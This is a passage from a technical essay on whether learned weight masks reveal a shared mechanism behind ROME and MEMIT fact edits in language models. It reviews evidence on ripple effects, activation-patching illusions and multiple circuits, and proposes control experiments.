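- "Prince Roger Nelson" should have the same new sibling (subject aliasing).
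- Prince's other siblings should remain (preservation), and so should his mother (relation specificity).

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and only questions whose required facts the model knew beforehand. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, accuracy was 26.5% for logical generalization and about 38% for each kind of compositionality. Accuracy on aliases was much higher, at least 86.8% in every setting they tried.

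The suppression account predicts that the model will give the old answer when an edit fails to spread. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models to see how the models answered.

| Model | Original object | No answer, such as "unknown" | Wrong object or unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| LLaMA 7B | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |

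Only about a quarter of the failures fit the prediction. The share may be somewhat higher among questions whose answers should change, because the sample was drawn from the whole benchmark, which also includes questions whose old answer is still correct, such as one about Prince's mother. But even if a third of the failures were on such questions, the old answer would account for only about 31% to 41% of the rest. Most of the time, the edit disturbs related knowledge.

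In-context editing is also hard for the suppression account to explain. It changes no weights, so the old fact is still in the model, but in Cohen and colleagues' tests it beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points on LLaMA and more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. An intact old fact therefore doesn't prevent a new one from spreading. How the prompt presents the new fact seems to matter a great deal, since Cao and colleagues got the opposite result with a different format. On 120 RippleEdits cases, their in-context edits scored 6% on the first kind of compositionality in LLaMA2, while ROME scored 20%.

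ROME's formula suggests a simpler reason for many of the failures. The edit responds to the key for "Prince" at one layer. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records never mentions Prince, so his key won't appear at that layer unless earlier layers have already identified him. A question about the new sibling produces that person's key, which the edit wasn't designed to change. An alias, by contrast, probably produces a key close to the original one. A method that completely erased the old association from the edited matrix would still fail on the founder and sibling questions.

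## Which results would show a common mechanism

Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits share critical positions because one mask reverses most held-out edits. At least four explanations predict that result, and theirs is only one of them:

- Shared positions: every edit relies on the same small set of weights in the edited matrix, and the mask removes the part of each update that falls there.
- General correction: the mask weakens any strong signal from the edited layer. It does this partly by deleting original weights, so the updates at the deleted positions needn't matter much.
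- Shared form and route: edits depend on different weights, but each adds one strong signal at the subject's last token, and later attention carries it to the end of the prompt. The mask changes the layer's output in a way that disrupts this transfer, and many other sets of deletions would do the same.
- Repeated answers: the mask has adapted to the objects and relations in its training data. It reverses a new edit from French to English because it saw many such edits in training.

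A general correction and a disrupted route could each explain some of the reversals. The general correction would also counteract strong signals unrelated to editing, whereas disrupting the route would affect only signals that later attention picks up.

### A mask can create what it seems to find

Training a mask can build something new in a network as well as find something already there. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) trained an image classifier, used the result to choose a mask, and applied the mask to the network's original random, untrained weights. The masked network correctly classified 80% of handwritten digits in the MNIST test set and 24% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Random masks did no better than guessing on MNIST. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) cites 65.4% on CIFAR-10 for masks trained by gradient descent,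 and reports masks on random weights that match the performance of a trained network.

These masks worked on test images, so success on new examples doesn't show that a network had an ability before masking. Similarly, Holmov and colleagues' mask generalizes to held-out edits, but it could counter them through a mechanism that exists only once the mask is in place.

A shared mask can't contain the native language of a speaker who wasn't in the data it was trained on. If it restores the right language for many such speakers, more often than favouring common answers would, the information must come from the model. The random-network results therefore barely weaken the evidence that old facts survive an edit. They are a bigger problem for the claim about positions, because a mask could restore old facts without deleting anything that edits particularly depend on.

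Deleting weights can also add a signal. Suppose two hidden units are always equally active on people's names, and one row of the matrix has a weight of 2 for one unit and −2 for the other, so their contributions cancel. If a mask deletes the −2, the row's output rises by twice the activity of one unit, whether or not the model has been edited. A matrix with ten million weights has many combinations that nearly cancel, and training the mask can select the deletions that favour the original objects.

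### Pathways the model doesn't normally use

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a similar problem with activation patching. Researchers using this method run a model on one prompt but replace part of an internal vector with the corresponding part from another prompt. If the answer changes to fit the other prompt, they infer that the model keeps the relevant information in that part of the vector. The paper shows that this inference can fail when gradient descent chooses the direction to patch.

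Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. An input x sets hidden unit A to x, unit B to 0 and unit C to x, and the output is 2B + C. The output normally comes entirely from C, because A has no effect on it and B is always zero. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in values from its run on 5, along the direction that weights A and B equally. The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. Replacing C would give the same output, but this patch works by using the difference in A between the two runs to make B nonzero.

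They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to Mary. Patching one direction in an MLP reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix ignores, the reduction was only 13.5%. Replacing the MLP's entire activation slightly increased the preference. The direction had passed a held-out test with different names, places and sentence templates. They even found such directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices.

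The finding applies to ROME too. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, ROME edits are nearly equivalent to interventions along a single direction, and those interventions also stop working without the component of the direction that the output matrix maps to zero. ROME can therefore succeed by opening a dormant pathway in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at almost any layer. Makelov and colleagues don't regard this as a fault in ROME, because an edit is supposed to change the model. But a successful edit doesn't show that the layer stores the fact, just as a successful mask doesn't show that the deleted weights sustained the edit.

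### Replies to the warning

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They applied the same test to the copying network's unit C, which both sides accept as genuine. Because the output is 2B + C, raising C by 2 while lowering B by 1 leaves it unchanged, so part of the C direction also has no effect on the output. When they removed that part, patching 5 into the run on input 1 gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject a direction that does carry the signal.

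Wu and colleagues also point out that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 Small changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect matters because several components can combine to change an answer. For factual recall, Wu and colleagues object that each direction came from a single pair of facts, and they would instead train on many facts and test on others.

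Holmov and colleagues meet that standard, but the masks on random networks and the direction for names also passed held-out tests. Passing such tests rules out memorization of the training examples, but it doesn't show whether the mechanism already existed or training created it.

Makelov and colleagues recommend checking more than the final answer. One such check would compare the edited layer's output at "Curie" in the unedited, edited and masked models. If the mask removes the edit, that output should return close to its unedited value. If the output stays far from that value even though the model answers "radium" again, the mask must be compensating for the edit.

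### Is there only one set of weights to find?

Recent work suggests that a network's behavior often has many possible explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every subnetwork, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly on their own. The number of possible explanations grew rapidly with the width of the network, but fell when they trained it on several functions at once. Language models are much larger and do much more, so it isn't obvious how the result applies to them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why.

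Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two subnetworks in GPT-2 that perform the same name-choosing task but have few connections in common. They found the first by training a mask over the connections between attention heads and MLPs, and the second by training another mask with a penalty for reusing the first subnetwork's connections. The two had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each chose the correct name every time with all other connections cut. They shared 96 connections, an IoU of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 connections.

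Cutting either subnetwork's connections reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, roughly the level of guessing. Yet cutting the smaller subnetwork leaves 1,193 of the larger one's 1,289 connections in place. Either the 96 shared connections are important, or the thousands of extra connections interfere. An ability can therefore fail after a deletion even though a largely different set of connections could support it. This weakens the argument from blocked edits, because ROME's lower success with the mask in place doesn't show that only the masked weights could sustain an edit.

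*Query Circuits* (2025) calls it standard practice to remove a subnetwork and test the rest of the model. On two sets of exam questions, the rest of the model scored only about as well as randomly built subnetworks. Such low scores are easy to get, so the result means more if deleting other connections does less harm. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) makes that comparison for telling animate from inanimate nouns. Deleting the 20 highest-scoring connections in GPT-2 reduced accuracy to 1.9%, while the most damaging of 100 other sets of 20 left it at 93.2%. Three runs with different random seeds and examples also found nearly the same subnetwork (IoU of at least 0.8).

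These results are good evidence that some functions depend heavily on a few connections. The agreement between runs is weaker evidence that no other set would work, because the method ranks connections by estimated effect and doesn't search for other sets. Chen and colleagues found their low-overlap alternative by penalizing overlap.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions if only one explanation were true.

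| Control | Shared positions | General correction | Shared form and route | Repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mask deleting as many weights in each dimension | Reverses few edits | Could reverse many | Could reverse many | Reverses few edits |
| Masks trained on separate sets of edits | Overlap as much as masks for the same edits | Overlap less, but work on both sets | Overlap less, but work on both sets | Overlap and transfer if the objects match |
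| New mask that can't delete the old mask's positions | Reverses few edits | Reverses most edits | Reverses most edits | Reverses edits with familiar objects |
| Separate mask for each edit | Same core positions every time | Positions vary, but masks transfer | Positions vary, and masks rarely transfer | Masks transfer between edits with the same objects |
| Old values restored instead of zeros | Works about as well | Works much less well | Works much less well | Works for familiar objects at most |
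| Random rank-one update in place of an edit | Mask removes less of it, unless edits share columns | Mask counteracts it | Mask counteracts it only if later attention carries it | Mask still favours familiar objects |
| Objects absent from training | Same success | Same success | Same success | Large fall |
| Another method, same layer | Works if the method relies on the same positions | Works on any strong edit | Works less well on AlphaEdit | Works if the objects are familiar |
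| Another layer | Little transfer | Little transfer | Little transfer | Little transfer |

Holmov and colleagues don't report any of these controls for the learned mask. Their closest experiments were testing on unseen relations, where the objects may not be new, and restoring old values at positions chosen without training. Baser and colleagues tested transfer between MEMIT, AlphaEdit and three related methods.

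The case for shared positions would be strong if restoring the old values reversed nearly as many edits as zeroing does, a new mask that can't use the old positions failed, and the original mask worked on unfamiliar objects. The new mask's failure would be the strongest single result, since all three rival explanations predict that this mask would reverse at least the edits with familiar objects. But training the new mask can also fail for other reasons, such as badly chosen settings, so the other two results would still matter. Success on unfamiliar objects would be much weaker evidence by itself, because a general correction would work on them too.

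### Making the controls informative

A matched random mask would test whether it matters which weights are deleted, or only how many are deleted from each dimension. It would delete the same share of each dimension as the learned mask, such as 74.6% of the weights in dimension 214 of GPT-2 XL, but choose the weights at random. If it reversed nearly as many edits as the learned mask, the number of weights deleted from each dimension would matter more than the exact weights. A random mask spread evenly over the matrix can't test this because it doesn't match the learned mask's share in each dimension.

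Overlap between masks needs a lower and an upper reference point. The lower one is the overlap between two unrelated masks, which is an IoU of about 5% if each deletes 10% of a matrix, and more if both concentrate on the same dimensions. The upper one is the overlap between masks trained on the same edits from different random seeds. If this is also low, as it was when Bayazit and colleagues removed facts from GPT-2, the comparison can't show whether different edits share parameters.

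Researchers could avoid this problem by training a new mask that can't delete the old mask's positions and measuring how many edits it reverses. They could adapt Chen and colleagues' penalty, or fix the mask at one in the old positions during training. In GPT-2 XL, this would still leave about nine million weights to choose from. There is some reason to expect the new mask to work, since deleting the largest updates reverses most edits and mostly removes weights that the old mask keeps. But that approach deletes 30% of the matrix and chooses new positions for every edit, so it doesn't show how many edits a fixed mask could reverse by deleting 10%.

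A separate mask for each edit is easy to overfit, because training adjusts ten million entries to fit a single prompt. Limiting each mask to the fewest deletions that reverse its edit would help. Testing these small masks on other edits would also be more informative than measuring how much they overlap.

Restoring the old values is half of a more complete test. The other half removes the original weights and keeps what the edit added. In the worked example, the Curie edit raised a weight from 0.3 to 1.5. The mask sets it to 0, restoration sets it back to 0.3, and the other half of the test would set it to 1.2. If making this last change at all the masked positions reversed most edits, the mask would not need to remove any of the update to reverse them. If neither half reversed most edits alone but setting the weights to 0 did, the reversals would depend on removing the original weights and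 the update together, which none of the four explanations predicts by itself.

A completely random update would have almost no effect at "Curie", because two random directions in 6,400 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/80. A better control would keep the part of a real ROME update that responds to Curie's key and replace the value change with a random one of equal length. In each row, the mask would then remove the same fraction of the random change as of the real one, because that fraction depends only on the key. If the mask removed a larger share of the real change overall, real edits must be concentrated in the rows it targets. If it removed little of either change but still brought the model's output back towards normal, it would be acting as a general correction.

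To test on objects that don't appear in training, researchers could randomly split the objects into two halves, one for training and one for testing, and keep only facts whose original and new objects are in the same half. About half the facts would remain, so the 4,700 facts in the ROME experiment would give roughly 1,200 for training and 1,200 for testing. Researchers would still need to compare the result with the score of a model that ignores the subject.

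Transfer between methods is limited evidence for a common mechanism. Baser and colleagues' masks restored the old top prediction on 70% of edits made by other methods, but shared positions, a general correction or repeated answers would each produce some transfer. Holmov and colleagues trained separate masks for ROME and MEMIT and don't report testing either mask on the other method's edits. Such a test would have to use the same matrix for both methods.

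Moving the mask unchanged to another layer can't separate the explanations either, because the hidden units in different layers don't correspond. A more useful test would rely on the rows, which do correspond because every layer writes to the same entries of the residual stream. It would delete as many weights from each row of the new layer's matrix as the original mask did, but choose them at random within the row. If this reversed edits made in the new layer, it would suggest that the mask works by cutting what a layer writes to certain entries of the residual stream, and that the exact positions of the deleted weights in the matrix matter little.
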